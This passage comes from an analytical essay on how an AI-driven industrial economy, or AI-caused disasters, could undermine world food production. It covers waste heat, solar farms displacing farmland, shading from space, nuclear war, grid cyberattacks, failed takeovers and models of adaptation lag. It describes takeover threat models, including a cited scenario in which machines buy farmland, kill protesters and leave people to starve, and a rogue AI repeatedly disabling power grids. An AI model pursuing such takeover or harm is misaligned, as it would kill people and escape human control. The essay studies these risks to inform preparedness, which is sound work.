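Waste heat is an escalating disruption, but it can stop quickly. If the machines shut down, the extra heating would end that day and the ocean would cool over the following years.

### Long-lived gases and pollution

Carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries after the machines stopped. People now release about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year from fossil fuels. If those emissions doubled every year, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would double in six or seven years. Waste heat alone would reach 4 W per square metre at about the same time, so farmers would have to cope with both.

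The fuel would then run out. Nachtrieb and Smith list about 639,000 exajoules of coal, oil and gas, enough for a thousand years at the present rate of total energy use. If use doubled every year, they would last nine and a half years. Binder also expects cheap oil to run short once the economy has grown severalfold, though coal and gas would last much longer. He thinks climate effects would limit fossil fuel use before scarcity did, but this assumes that whoever runs the economy cares about the climate.

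Burning all fossil fuels would probably not cause a runaway greenhouse effect. The simulations in *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) suggest that no plausible amount of man-made greenhouse gas could do so, although it could still trigger the collapse of ice sheets. This finding doesn't cover waste heat, which has no comparable limit as long as there is nuclear fuel. It also may not cover the much more potent industrial gases that RAND has studied as a possible cause of extinction.

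How quickly other pollutants build up depends on how long they last. Once a factory's emissions level off, the amount in the environment eventually steadies at yearly emissions multiplied by the pollutant's average lifetime in years. Smoke that lasts a week reaches that level almost at once. A chemical that lasts a century keeps building up for generations after the factories stop growing, and it stays in the soil so long, even if they close, that the loss is effectively permanent for anyone growing food.

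### Farmland

The heat calculations apply only if farms still exist. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario in which the machine economy buys the farmland. They call this unintentional omnicide because nearly everyone dies without anyone having intended to kill them.

In the story, AI systems take over business correspondence by 2026 and humanoid robots become commonplace from 2027. Some countries give robots legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers of goods, so that whole industries consist of robots serving robots. People lose their economic importance and then their political power. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. Pollution toxic to people also rises in some places,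 since it doesn't affect machines. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others die within a few years after farming stops worldwide, largely from starvation.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote the story to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't present it as inevitable. Its dates are already hard to believe. They imagine robots making up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities soon after 2027. That would take tens of millions of humanoid robots, and manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025.

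The economic mechanism is more plausible than the dates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder describes solar panels that would deliver about 40 W per square metre in a sunny place, averaged over day and night. In a year, a hectare of them would supply about 250 times the energy in the grain from an average hectare of wheat. Farms survive next to solar panels today because demand for electricity is limited and people will pay for food. If the economy could use any amount of power, limited demand would no longer protect farms. Spending on food would still protect them as long as people had money, because food prices would rise as farms closed, making the remaining farms more profitable. The scenario therefore depends on people losing their income and their power to make laws, as well as on panels being a better use of the land.

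An AI with a free choice of sites would have good reason to start with deserts, which are sunny and mostly empty. At 40 W per square metre, the whole Sahara would supply about 18 times the energy people use now, which is a little over four doublings. The next doubling would need another area the size of the Sahara, and the one after that would need two more. A hundredfold rise would take about 50 million square kilometres, a third of the world's land and roughly the area people now use for crops and grazing. Farmers might see no change for years and then lose most of their land within two or three doublings.

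The loss would grow until the land ran out, and would then last as long as the panels stayed in place. The soil under them might recover more easily than the soil of a polluted field.

### Sunlight intercepted in space

Collectors in orbit around the sun would avoid the shortage of land, but late in the economy's growth they would harm farming by shading the Earth. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, an economy would need 44 doublings from today's level to use the sun's entire output. If it spread its collectors evenly around the sun, they would block the same share of the Earth's sunlight as they caught of the sun's output. At 1%, the dimming would roughly cancel the heating from today's greenhouse gases, so people might welcome it. At 10%, 3.3 doublings later, the world would be about 7°C colder even without feedbacks. That approaches the cooling a year after the large nuclear war that Coupe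 and colleagues simulated, but it would last longer because the collectors, unlike the war's soot, would stay up.

The loss of sunlight would grow during construction and be permanent afterwards. An AI could avoid this by leaving a gap for light to reach the Earth, if it cared enough to give up that tiny share.

The AI economy might also shade the Earth earlier, to keep its machinery cool. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) mentions that orbiting mirrors or lenses could reduce incoming sunlight. Blocking about 17% of it would offset 40 W per square metre of waste heat. Crops would then have a sixth less light at normal temperatures, which is much better than a nuclear winter. But shading can offset at most the 238 W per square metre that the Earth absorbs, and offsetting that much would block all daylight.

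### How fast an automated economy could double

All of these dates depend on the doubling time. World energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, so it doubled roughly every 32 years.

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that the supply of workers has been the main limit on economic growth. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If AI could do all the work, including physical work through robots, nearly all output could go into building more machines. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself.

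In one estimate, an AI economy's output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. If half the output went to people instead of new machines, it would be 20 months. The cost of the robots makes little difference to the result, because a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work.

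Growth would start more slowly than this, because robots and the machine tools for building them are scarce today. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. If total energy use also took about six years to quadruple and then doubled every one or two years, it would reach a hundred times today's level after about 11 to 15 years instead of 6.6.

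Binder's estimate uses the production methods of 2017. In *Cheap Power* he asks how much faster energy production could grow with better designs. A power system's growth is limited by how long it takes to generate as much energy as went into building it. To shorten that time, he designed solar panels of thin plastic film that would last only a year, and batteries made largely from iron ore. Including 1,000 km of transmission lines and storage for the night, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once he added factories and transport delays, it could double in ten days to a month. This limit applies only to energy production. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they might limit the economy's growth more.

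| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to 100 times today's energy use | Time to 1,000 times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Slow end of Binder's limit for advanced solar power | 7 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate | 6.6 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | Near Binder's estimate without fossil fuels | 13 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| 4.6 years | Recent growth in AI's power demand | 31 years | 46 years | 15 years |
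| 32 years | Growth in world energy use since 1964 | 215 years | 323 years | 108 years |

At the growth rate in the bottom row, people would have several generations to respond to each tenfold increase. With a one-year doubling time, they would have about as long as it takes to plan and build a large factory in many countries.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth, at least at first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what would happen if demand for robots suddenly became enormous. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Current world output of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030,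 but would need unusual luck to be making more than 15 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years. But Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run everything, and they mostly set aside robots that build more robots, which is the source of Binder's fast growth, so their figures are a better guide to the first few years than to the tenth.

War production also shows that rapid growth is physically possible for single products. In the Second World War, the United States increased its output of fighter planes by a factor of 2.8 each year. But it did this by converting car factories, and a whole economy can't grow just by switching factories from one product to another.

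Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions whether a shortage of capable workers is the main obstacle to technologies such as vast solar collectors in space. It calls comparisons with fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, weak evidence about machines. The paper doesn't forecast slow growth. Epoch AI wants estimates of how hard particular technologies would be to build, and knows of only one public example that uses explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's solar design.

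An older Coefficient Giving report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found explosive growth by 2100 plausible, but took seriously the objections that growth of 30% a year has no precedent, that research brings diminishing returns, and that a few tasks might resist automation. Binder replies that his calculation needs no new research. He also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the economy could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. This is a reasonable answer about growth, but a twentyfold rise would produce only 0.8 W per square metre of waste heat, less than a third of today's greenhouse heating. Waste heat would reach dangerous levels only with further growth, which depends on his less certain argument that the last tasks would be automated.

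Whether anyone would choose to grow this fast is a separate question. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder explains that competition would make restraint unstable, since a country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on an online forum objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but offers little evidence of how likely it is. I think this is right about the calculation, which assumes full automation and gives a maximum growth rate. The competition argument is also weaker after an AI takeover, because a single AI in uncontested control would have no rivals.

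### Where growth on Earth might stop

Doubling can't continue for long on one planet. Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a technological species: it grows until it destroys itself, it levels off, or it moves its industry into space. An AI's growth could also level off, and whether people survived would depend on the level it reached.

Several things might stop the growth. The table compares the waste heat if all the energy came from nuclear or fossil sources with the land needed if it all came from solar panels. The figures for warming from waste heat come from Balbi and Lingam's formula, which underestimates it.

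| Energy use compared with today | What might stop growth there | Waste heat (W per square metre) | Eventual warming, without feedbacks | Share of land under panels, if all solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Demand levels off | 0.1 | Under 0.1°C | 1% |
| 20 times | One task in 20 still needs people | 0.8 | 0.2°C | 7% |
| 50 times | Tin for solar panels runs short | 2 | 0.6°C | 17% |
| 300 times | Panels cover all the land | 12 | 3.6°C | 100% |
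| 11,000 times | The surface reaches boiling point | 440 | 85°C | Not possible |

If a shortage of demand, workers or materials stopped growth early, people would face a moderate permanent loss. They could breed crops for the new climate and move farms to land the machines had left free. But shortages of materials may not limit growth for long. Binder estimates that caesium and iodine reserves would run out at around five times today's energy use, but seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other solar panel designs might do without caesium. Copper would start to run short only when panels covered most of the land.

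If physical limits stopped growth instead, it would probably stop at a level too high for people. Solar power could keep growing until panels covered all the land, leaving nowhere to farm. Heat would stop a nuclear-powered economy only when it began to damage the machines, which can tolerate much more heat than people can. The theoretical efficiency of a power station is 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_C is the temperature of its surroundings and T_H that of its steam, both in kelvin. With steam at 600 K, warming the surroundings from 290 K to 330 K lowers this from 52% to 45%. That 40 K rise might be enough for the Earth to lose its oceans, but it would reduce the station's output by only about an eighth.

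Zhu and Zhu describe a path on which energy use rises as close as possible to the level that would make ecosystems collapse, then stays there. The AI would have to stop increasing its energy use for the sake of living things. It would have to do so early, because the ocean warms slowly and temperatures would keep rising for years after energy use levelled off.

Moving industry into space would help if the number of machines on Earth fell or at least stopped growing. Zhu and Zhu suggest moving data centres into orbit to keep their heat away from the biosphere, although the launches would add heat and the radiators would have to cover several square kilometres. An AI might keep expanding on Earth while it built in space, since it would need factories and rockets to get there. Any power it beamed back to Earth would also end up as heat there.

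Shutting the economy down later might not undo the damage either. In *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (2016), a modelled planet that had become a moist greenhouse did not simply return to its earlier state when the extra heating ended. But Leconte and colleagues found that the upper atmosphere stayed too dry for the oceans to escape to space this way, so the danger is uncertain. If it is real, an economy that passed the threshold for even a few decades could cause a permanent loss.

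## Which AI disasters would be one-off shocks after all?

An AI economy would keep making conditions worse only if it survived and kept growing. Many AI disasters would end before that happened. AI might help to start a nuclear war, disable power grids, or attempt a takeover that people defeat with heavy losses. In each case, most of the new damage would stop when the attack ended, and the existing food models would apply at least in part.

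### A nuclear war in which AI played a part

Soot from a nuclear war would block the same amount of sunlight whether a general, a faulty warning system or a hostile AI started the war, so the nuclear-winter model by Rivers and colleagues applies directly. But the model's best case depends on working factories and continued trade, and a war would damage both.

Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimated the damage to industry by combining the area each weapon would destroy with a public map of industrial sites. They then used seven past disruptions to estimate how much further output falls when suppliers disappear. A Russian attack with 2,030 warheads would cut US industrial output by about 58%. If Russia suffered similar damage, world output would fall by at least 20%. The world would still have most of its factories, but the losses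 would be concentrated in two cold countries, where resilient foods would have to come mainly from factories.

Trade would probably suffer more. Jehn and colleagues built their trade model from 2022 data on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, leaving out the smallest three-quarters of trade flows. They assumed that each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields and that nobody finds new trading partners. Only 37 million tonnes of soot is enough to cause the 50–100% drop in imports mentioned earlier, because the cold ruins harvests in large exporters such as the United States, Canada and Russia. Australia is the only major wheat exporter left. With 150 million tonnes, the amount in the standard food plans, most countries lose almost all their imports.

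This makes Rivers and colleagues' estimate without trade (68% of needs) a better guide than their estimate with trade (109%). The trade model leaves out the extra food that some countries could export thanks to resilient foods. But it also leaves out export bans, which would worsen shortages.

A nuclear war would not be a one-off shock if an AI had started it deliberately and could still act afterwards. The AI might sabotage the new food factories, or begin its own industrial expansion while people were short of food. The soot would still clear on schedule, but the disruption caused by the AI would grow in the meantime.

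### A cyberattack on power grids

Malicious code can destroy machines as well as switch them off. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Engineers might restore power within days if attackers only switched equipment off, but large transformers are often custom-built and take one to two years to make even when industry is working. A worldwide attack that destroyed them could therefore cause a global catastrophic infrastructure loss.

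The main estimate of what this would do to harvests comes from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They divided the world's cropland into squares about 9 km across and compared yields in places that use a lot of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery with yields in places that use little, allowing for climate and soil. For each crop they fitted an equation of the form

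ln(yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is an input or a local condition and each β measures its effect. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the yield, losing an input removes a percentage of the harvest instead of a fixed number of tonnes.

They then reduced the inputs to what would remain. In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, and electric irrigation pumps stop. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticide, and rely on draft cattle and manure.

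| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The 2025 review by García Martínez and colleagues gives a 37% loss for wheat. That matches the first-year figure here, so it probably understates the loss in later years. Parts of central Europe could lose 75% of their harvests, while much of Africa would lose far less because farmers there use fewer inputs.

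The real losses would probably be larger than Moersdorf and colleagues estimate. They lacked adequate data on seeds, and most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy from companies. Their equation also gives higher rice yields without pesticides, which is implausible and may result from poorly matched data. Earlier research estimated the overall loss at 60%.

The model includes no recovery, so after the first year it describes a permanent loss. Even so, there might be nearly enough food in total. If harvests fell by 45% and people ate the crops that now go to livestock and biofuel (a gain of about 70%), they would have 0.55 × 1.7, or about 94%, of the calories they get today. With a 60% loss, they would have about 68%.

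Denkenberger and colleagues likewise conclude that pre-industrial yields could feed everyone in principle. The harder problem is getting food to people, or people to food, without trucks. They propose converting cars into carts that animals can pull, and broadcasting instructions from 10 shortwave radio transmitters to 4,000 receivers. The radio equipment would cost about $5 million, and 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport.

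In the trade model, infrastructure loss cuts most countries' imports by 25–50%, roughly half as much as the sunlight reduction does. Yields fall more evenly around the world, so more countries can keep exporting. But Jehn and colleagues count only the effect of smaller harvests. They accept that infrastructure loss could be the worse of the two disasters, because ships would also run out of fuel.

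A grid that attackers keep disabling would never recover, so people would need to know who was responsible and whether the attackers still had access. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a simulated committee of senior US officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to work out who was behind the attack.

### A takeover attempt that fails

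A failed takeover could involve a nuclear war, a cyberattack or both. People might also disable the grid themselves. Denkenberger and colleagues mention cutting power worldwide to stop a rogue artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every task at least as well as people. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the global internet and exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to produce an electromagnetic pulse, both as responses to an imminent catastrophe.

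The infrastructure-loss model would apply to a failed takeover that left the sky clear. If cities had also burned, the closest match would be the combined case in the trade model, where many countries lose 70–100% of their imports. The combined damage is less than the sum of the two effects, because infrastructure loss can do little further damage to a harvest that the cold has already ruined. But most factory foods would be unavailable without a grid.

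Recovery would depend on how sure people were that the AI was gone. If copies of it might survive on stored computers, restoring power could restart the attack, so governments might keep the grid off long after engineers could repair it. Farm fuel would last only about a year. If the grid stayed off longer than that, farmers' losses would move from the first column of the table to the second, and the one-off shock would become a loss that continued for as long as people suspected the AI had survived.

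### When one shock follows another

A surviving AI might also strike again each time people began to recover. Repeated shocks fall between a single shock and a permanent loss. Suppose that a shock of size A arrives every T years and fades with an e-folding time of d years. Just before each new shock, a fraction e^(−T/d) of the previous peak remains, and the new shock adds A to it. The peaks therefore build up to a level P at which

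P = A + P · e^(−T/d)

which gives

P = A / (1 − e^(−T/d))

When T and d are both 3.5 years, the peaks reach 1.58 A. Disruption averages A · d/T over time, which here equals A, so people are on average as badly off as if a single shock had stayed at its peak forever.

| Years between shocks (d = 3.5 years) | Peak | Lowest point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.58 A | 0.58 A | 1.00 A |
| 7 | 1.16 A | 0.16 A | 0.50 A |
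| 14 | 1.02 A | 0.02 A | 0.25 A |

Food stores make the interval even more important, because people can refill them only when they produce more than they eat. In the earlier example of a 60% shortfall, a 12-month store and a new food source that supplied 30% of needs after a year were enough to feed everyone through a single shock.

If the same shock recurs every 3.5 years, people have only about five months of food stored when the second shock hits, and they run out about a year later. From then on the shortfall never drops below 30%, so the new source never produces a surplus and people can't rebuild their stores.

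With seven years between shocks, the same source produces just enough to replace the food lost. Each shock removes 2.1 years' worth of food (0.6 × 3.5), and the source produces 2.1 years' worth (0.3 × 7) before the next. This holds only if people save every surplus and the shocks don't damage the new source.

The arithmetic also assumes that people are as capable after the fifth shock as after the first. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a scenario in which they might not be. People cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and then a pandemic or war leaves them unable to continue. The particles fall out within about five years, and the world warms by roughly 2°C per decade, about ten times the recent rate.

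The warming reaches survivors who are already short of fertiliser and fuel and may have lost their trade with other regions. Farmers might not know which crops to plant, because the scientists who could have predicted the weather would be gone, and even if they did, they might not have the right seed. Baum and colleagues call their discussion exploratory, but they can't rule out human extinction. Disasters can also partly cancel out, since a nuclear winter during severe global warming would leave average temperatures closer to normal. But the warming would return quickly once the soot cleared, which would happen within years.

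### Resilient foods compared with AI safety work

If some AI disasters are one-off shocks, preparing resilient foods would also protect people against part of the risk from AI. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), the main study comparing spending on resilient foods with spending on AGI safety, leaves out this benefit. It compares how much a dollar spent on each would do to preserve humanity's long-term potential.

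They gave each uncertain quantity a range of values and ran the calculation 32,000 times, drawing values from those ranges. One version used a survey of global catastrophe researchers, and the other used estimates by co-author Anders Sandberg. The survey version's averages are enough to reproduce the main part of the food calculation: a 0.6% chance of full-scale nuclear war each year, preparations that stay useful for 20 years, a 42% loss of humanity's potential if war occurs, and a 30% reduction in that loss from preparing.

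0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.3 ≈ 0.015

The preparations would therefore preserve about 1.5% of humanity's potential for roughly $80 million. The AI side of the model rests on the assumptions that there are about 500 safety researchers, that each costs $6 million over a career, and that doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes.

Resilient foods were probably more cost-effective than AI safety work. For the first money spent, the probability was 98% in the survey version and 99% in Sandberg's version. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the probabilities were 84% and 93%. In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues had made a similar comparison for infrastructure loss. The first money also did better than AI safety work in that comparison, but the result for the thirty-millionth dollar was about even in Sandberg's version.

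The high percentages reflect only uncertainty within the model. Only 8 of the 32 researchers answered the 2022 survey, and 4 of them were affiliated with ALLFED. Sandberg put the loss from a full-scale nuclear war at 7% of humanity's potential, a sixth of the survey's average. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about the distant future greatly reduces their overall confidence.

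Three reviewers assessed *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, and gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The most critical reviewer objected that the paper never compared resilient foods with doing nothing, so they could look good just because the case for AI safety work was weak. The reviewer also found it absurd that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war. The authors replied that their cost estimate was probably too low, and that they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety.

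The model treats the two risks as independent, but the paper points out that a nuclear war could prevent anyone from building AGI. In their reply to the reviewers, the authors added that AI in nuclear command systems could change the probability of war. Counting wars and blackouts caused by AI would make food preparation more valuable.

The paper also assumes that AGI would make food preparations useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a famine. It therefore counts no lives saved by resilient foods during or after a takeover, although these foods might help people survive a failed attempt at one.

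The assumption matters more if AGI arrives soon. Sandberg expected preparations to stay useful for about 75 years. If AGI arrived after ten years, the preparations would lose nearly nine-tenths of their value. In his version, the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods was only three or four times as cost-effective as AI safety work, so the shorter period would reverse that result if nothing else changed. The first dollars spent on resilient foods would still be more cost-effective, because their advantage was about a hundredfold.

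## How fast must people adapt when conditions keep getting worse?

Stored food can feed people until a shock fades. When conditions keep changing, people also have to keep adapting what they grow and how they grow it, fast enough to keep up.

A simple model can show how fast that is. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real food system. It reduces growing conditions to one number, here the average temperature, which rises at a speed of v degrees a year. People close the adaptation lag by switching seed, moving farms and replacing equipment, and the further behind they fall, the faster they do so. The response time r is the time in which they would cut the lag to 37% of its starting value if the temperature stopped changing. If x is the lag, then

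dx/dt = v − x/r

Here v widens the lag and x/r closes it. Food production fails when x rises above the tolerance L.

When conditions worsen at a steady rate, the lag between conditions and people's adaptation grows until it pushes people to adapt at that same rate, and then it stays constant. If conditions worsen at an ever-increasing rate, the lag keeps growing until adaptation fails.

The examples below use a response time of two years and a tolerance of 3°C. Two years is optimistic for farming, since plant breeders have to develop and test new seed before farmers can plant it.

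### A jump and a steady rise

Suppose the temperature jumps by A degrees and stays there, which is a permanent loss. The lag is then A · e^(−t/r), and it falls below the tolerance after

t = r · ln(A/L)

For a jump of 6°C, this takes 1.4 years. If farms produce nothing until then, a 12-month food store runs out about five months too early. Real harvests wouldn't drop to zero as soon as the lag exceeded the tolerance, so the store would last longer.

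A one-off shock is easier to adapt to. If the same 6°C change faded with an e-folding time of 3.5 years, the lag would fall below 3°C after about ten months, because people would be adapting while conditions recovered.

If the temperature rises at a steady speed, the lag grows until people are adapting exactly as fast as conditions change. It then settles at

x = v · r

People can cope indefinitely if v · r is less than L. With the numbers above, the critical speed is 1.5°C a year. At 0.03°C a year, which is close to the recent pace of global warming, the lag settles at 0.06°C. On these assumptions, people could keep up with warming about fifty times as fast as today's until it became too hot to farm.

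### What adaptation gains against exponential change

An escalating disruption has no steady speed. Suppose that v = v₀ · e^(gt), where v₀ is the speed at the start and g is the growth rate, equal to 0.69 divided by the doubling time. A lag that grows at the same rate has the form x = B · e^(gt). Putting this into the model gives gB = v₀ − B/r, so B = v₀ / (g + 1/r). Whatever lag people start with, after a few response times it is close to

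x = v₀ · e^(gt) / (g + 1/r)

This never settles. It reaches the tolerance at about

t = (1/g) · ln[L(g + 1/r) / v₀]

The logarithm matters most here. Improvements in r or L are inside it, so even large ones add little time.

Suppose warming starts at 0.03°C a year and the rate doubles every two years. Food production fails after 12.8 years, when the world is 7.2°C warmer and people have adapted to 4.2°C of that warming.

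| Response time | Food production fails after | Total warming by then |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation at all | 10.3 years | 3.0°C |
| 10 years | 11.0 years | 3.8°C |
| 2 years | 12.8 years | 7.2°C |
| 1 year | 14.1 years | 12°C |
| 3 months | 17.5 years | 38°C |

Adapting with a two-year response time gains only 2.5 years over not adapting. Halving the response time to one year gains another 1.3 years. Doubling the tolerance to 6°C gains two years, which is exactly one doubling time.

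People would also get little warning. After eight years, less than five years before food production fails, the lag is still under 0.6°C, which is less than a fifth of the tolerance. A government could reasonably conclude at that point that farmers were coping.

The example's starting rate of warming is probably too high for waste heat. It uses today's rate, which is mostly due to greenhouse gases, and assumes that all of this warming grows with the AI economy. Waste heat alone would at first raise the temperature by about 0.004°C a year, allowing for the heat the ocean absorbs. Food production would then fail about six years later than in the table.

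The doubling time matters much more than anything farmers do. With the same two-year response time and 3°C tolerance:

| Doubling time | Food production fails after | Gain from halving the response time | Total warming at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.9 years | 0.5 years | 5°C |
| 2 years | 12.8 years | 1.3 years | 7°C |
| 4.6 years | 28 years | 3.8 years | 13°C |
| 32 years | 183 years | 31 years | 71°C |

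The bottom row is absurd as a forecast, because nobody could farm outdoors in a world 71°C warmer. The model sets no limit on the temperature people can adapt to, provided they have time. In reality, slow growth would eventually make the world too hot for crops, even if farmers had kept up perfectly until then. The adaptation lag is the main problem only when growth is fast.

### The same problem in evolution

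Wild populations also have to keep up with a changing environment, and biologists have modelled this since the early 1990s. In the standard model, the environment favours a certain value of some trait, such as the date a bird lays its eggs. As conditions change, that value shifts, and the population evolves towards it because individuals closest to it leave the most offspring.

Lynch and Lande showed in 1993 that if the favoured value moves steadily, the population follows it at a constant distance. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives that distance as k · V_S/V_G, where k is the speed of change, V_S is larger when selection against a poor match is weaker, and V_G is the amount of genetic variation. This is the lag v · r from the simple model, with V_S/V_G as the response time in generations.

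A population also has a critical speed of environmental change, which Bürger and Lynch calculated in 1995. Beyond that speed, the population falls so far behind that each generation is smaller than the last, and extinction comes much sooner (*Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics*, 2016). *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a 2013 review by Kopp and Matuszewski, explains why continuous change is harder to survive than a sudden change. After a single jump, a large population can shrink for a while and still recover, much as people can live off stored food. Under continuous change, it has to sustain its numbers at all times, because a population that falls behind gets no chance to catch up. As it shrinks, it also loses genetic variation, so it adapts more slowly when it needs to adapt faster.

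Kopp and Matuszewski also describe an effect that might apply to farmers. When being poorly suited to its environment harms a population only mildly, the population is under little pressure to adapt and falls further behind as conditions change. It can then die out at a rate of change that a population under stronger pressure would survive. Similarly, farmers who lose 2% of their harvest to a changing climate may see no reason to pay for new seed.

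Populations can evolve only slowly to keep up with steadily changing conditions. Kopp and Matuszewski put the usual limit at about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, where the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ in the trait. A newer estimate by Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, is only 2–4%. They simulated 119,984 populations with characteristics drawn from field studies and steadily shifted the trait value that selection favoured. Only 5.1% of the populations survived the full 240,000 generations, and half were extinct within 141 generations. Even these results overstate survival, because the simulation restored each population to full size every generation.

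None of these numbers apply to farming, because farmers can replace every seed they plant in one season, while a wild population has to wait for better-suited individuals to outbreed the rest. But there is still a critical speed of change whenever the response takes time and tolerance is limited. Pagel and colleagues also point out that a population can change at a steady pace, and so appear to be keeping up, while falling further behind each generation. Judging whether farmers are coping therefore requires measuring how far they lag behind conditions, as well as how fast they are changing.

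Most of this theory assumes steady change, but *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (Roques, Patout and colleagues, 2020), work motivated mainly by drug resistance in microbes, derives a formula for a favoured value that moves in any pattern over time. If the movement keeps speeding up without limit, the loss of fitness also grows without limit, and the population can't adapt. For exponential movement, the formula gives the same lag as the simple model, v₀ · e^(gt) / (g + 1/r), once 1/r is replaced by a measure of how much new variation mutations supply. The result for exponential change therefore doesn't depend on the informal assumptions made above about farmers.

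Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, compared steady, accelerating and slowing change of the same total size. Populations tolerated less change when it accelerated than when it was steady, unless they had plenty of genetic variation or individuals could adjust within their own lifetimes. They also tolerated less when it slowed down, because the fastest change then came at the start. When the scenarios had the same maximum speed instead of the same total, slowing change was the least dangerous. Extinctions came later under accelerating change than under slowing change, which fits the late warning in the farming example.

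### Rate-induced tipping

Climate scientists and mathematicians call the general form of this failure rate-induced tipping. A system collapses because conditions change too fast, although it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, compare the system to a ball resting in a valley. The ball rolls along with the valley if the valley moves slowly, but if it moves quickly, the ball ends up on the far side of the hill and rolls away. They found this behaviour in models of a predator and its prey, ocean circulation and an electrical power grid.

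The farming model is a special case of the model in *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011). In that model, a system moves towards a changing equilibrium at a speed proportional to its distance from it. The system tips when that distance reaches a fixed "tipping radius", which corresponds to the tolerance in the farming model. Ashwin and colleagues show that the system can't yet have tipped if the equilibrium's highest speed so far, multiplied by the system's response time, is below the radius. In the farming example, this condition stops holding after 11.3 years, when the temperature is rising by 1.5°C a year. Farming fails a year and a half later because the lag takes time to build up.

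Ashwin and colleagues also show that a model like this can be too optimistic, because it assumes that the pull back towards equilibrium keeps strengthening with distance. In one of their examples the pull weakens far from equilibrium, and the critical speed is a quarter of what the simple model predicts. Farmers' ability to recover could weaken in a similar way, since those who have lost two harvests may have no money for new seed. If the tolerance in the farming example were cut to a quarter, food production would fail two doublings earlier, after 8.8 years instead of 12.8.

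When the pull weakens with distance, whether a population keeps up can also depend on how far behind it starts. *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022) analyses a model of sexual reproduction with this property. In that model, the lag stays moderate up to the critical speed and then suddenly grows without limit. A country still recovering from a war might therefore start too far behind to keep up with a speed of change that it could have handled in peacetime.

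The idea may extend to whole societies. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, found a sharp threshold in a model of one evolving species. The population survived when the favoured value moved three units over 1,200 time steps, but died out when it moved the same distance over 1,000. They suggest that a civilisation might survive a certain amount of warming over 200 years but not over two. This is a thought experiment, not a finding about any society, though the slower warming would almost certainly be easier to survive.

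### If people adapt faster and faster

The farming model keeps the response time fixed, but people might adapt faster over time, perhaps because AI systems design new crops and run the farms. If the response time halved each time the speed of change doubled, the lag would stay at about 0.06°C and never reach the tolerance.

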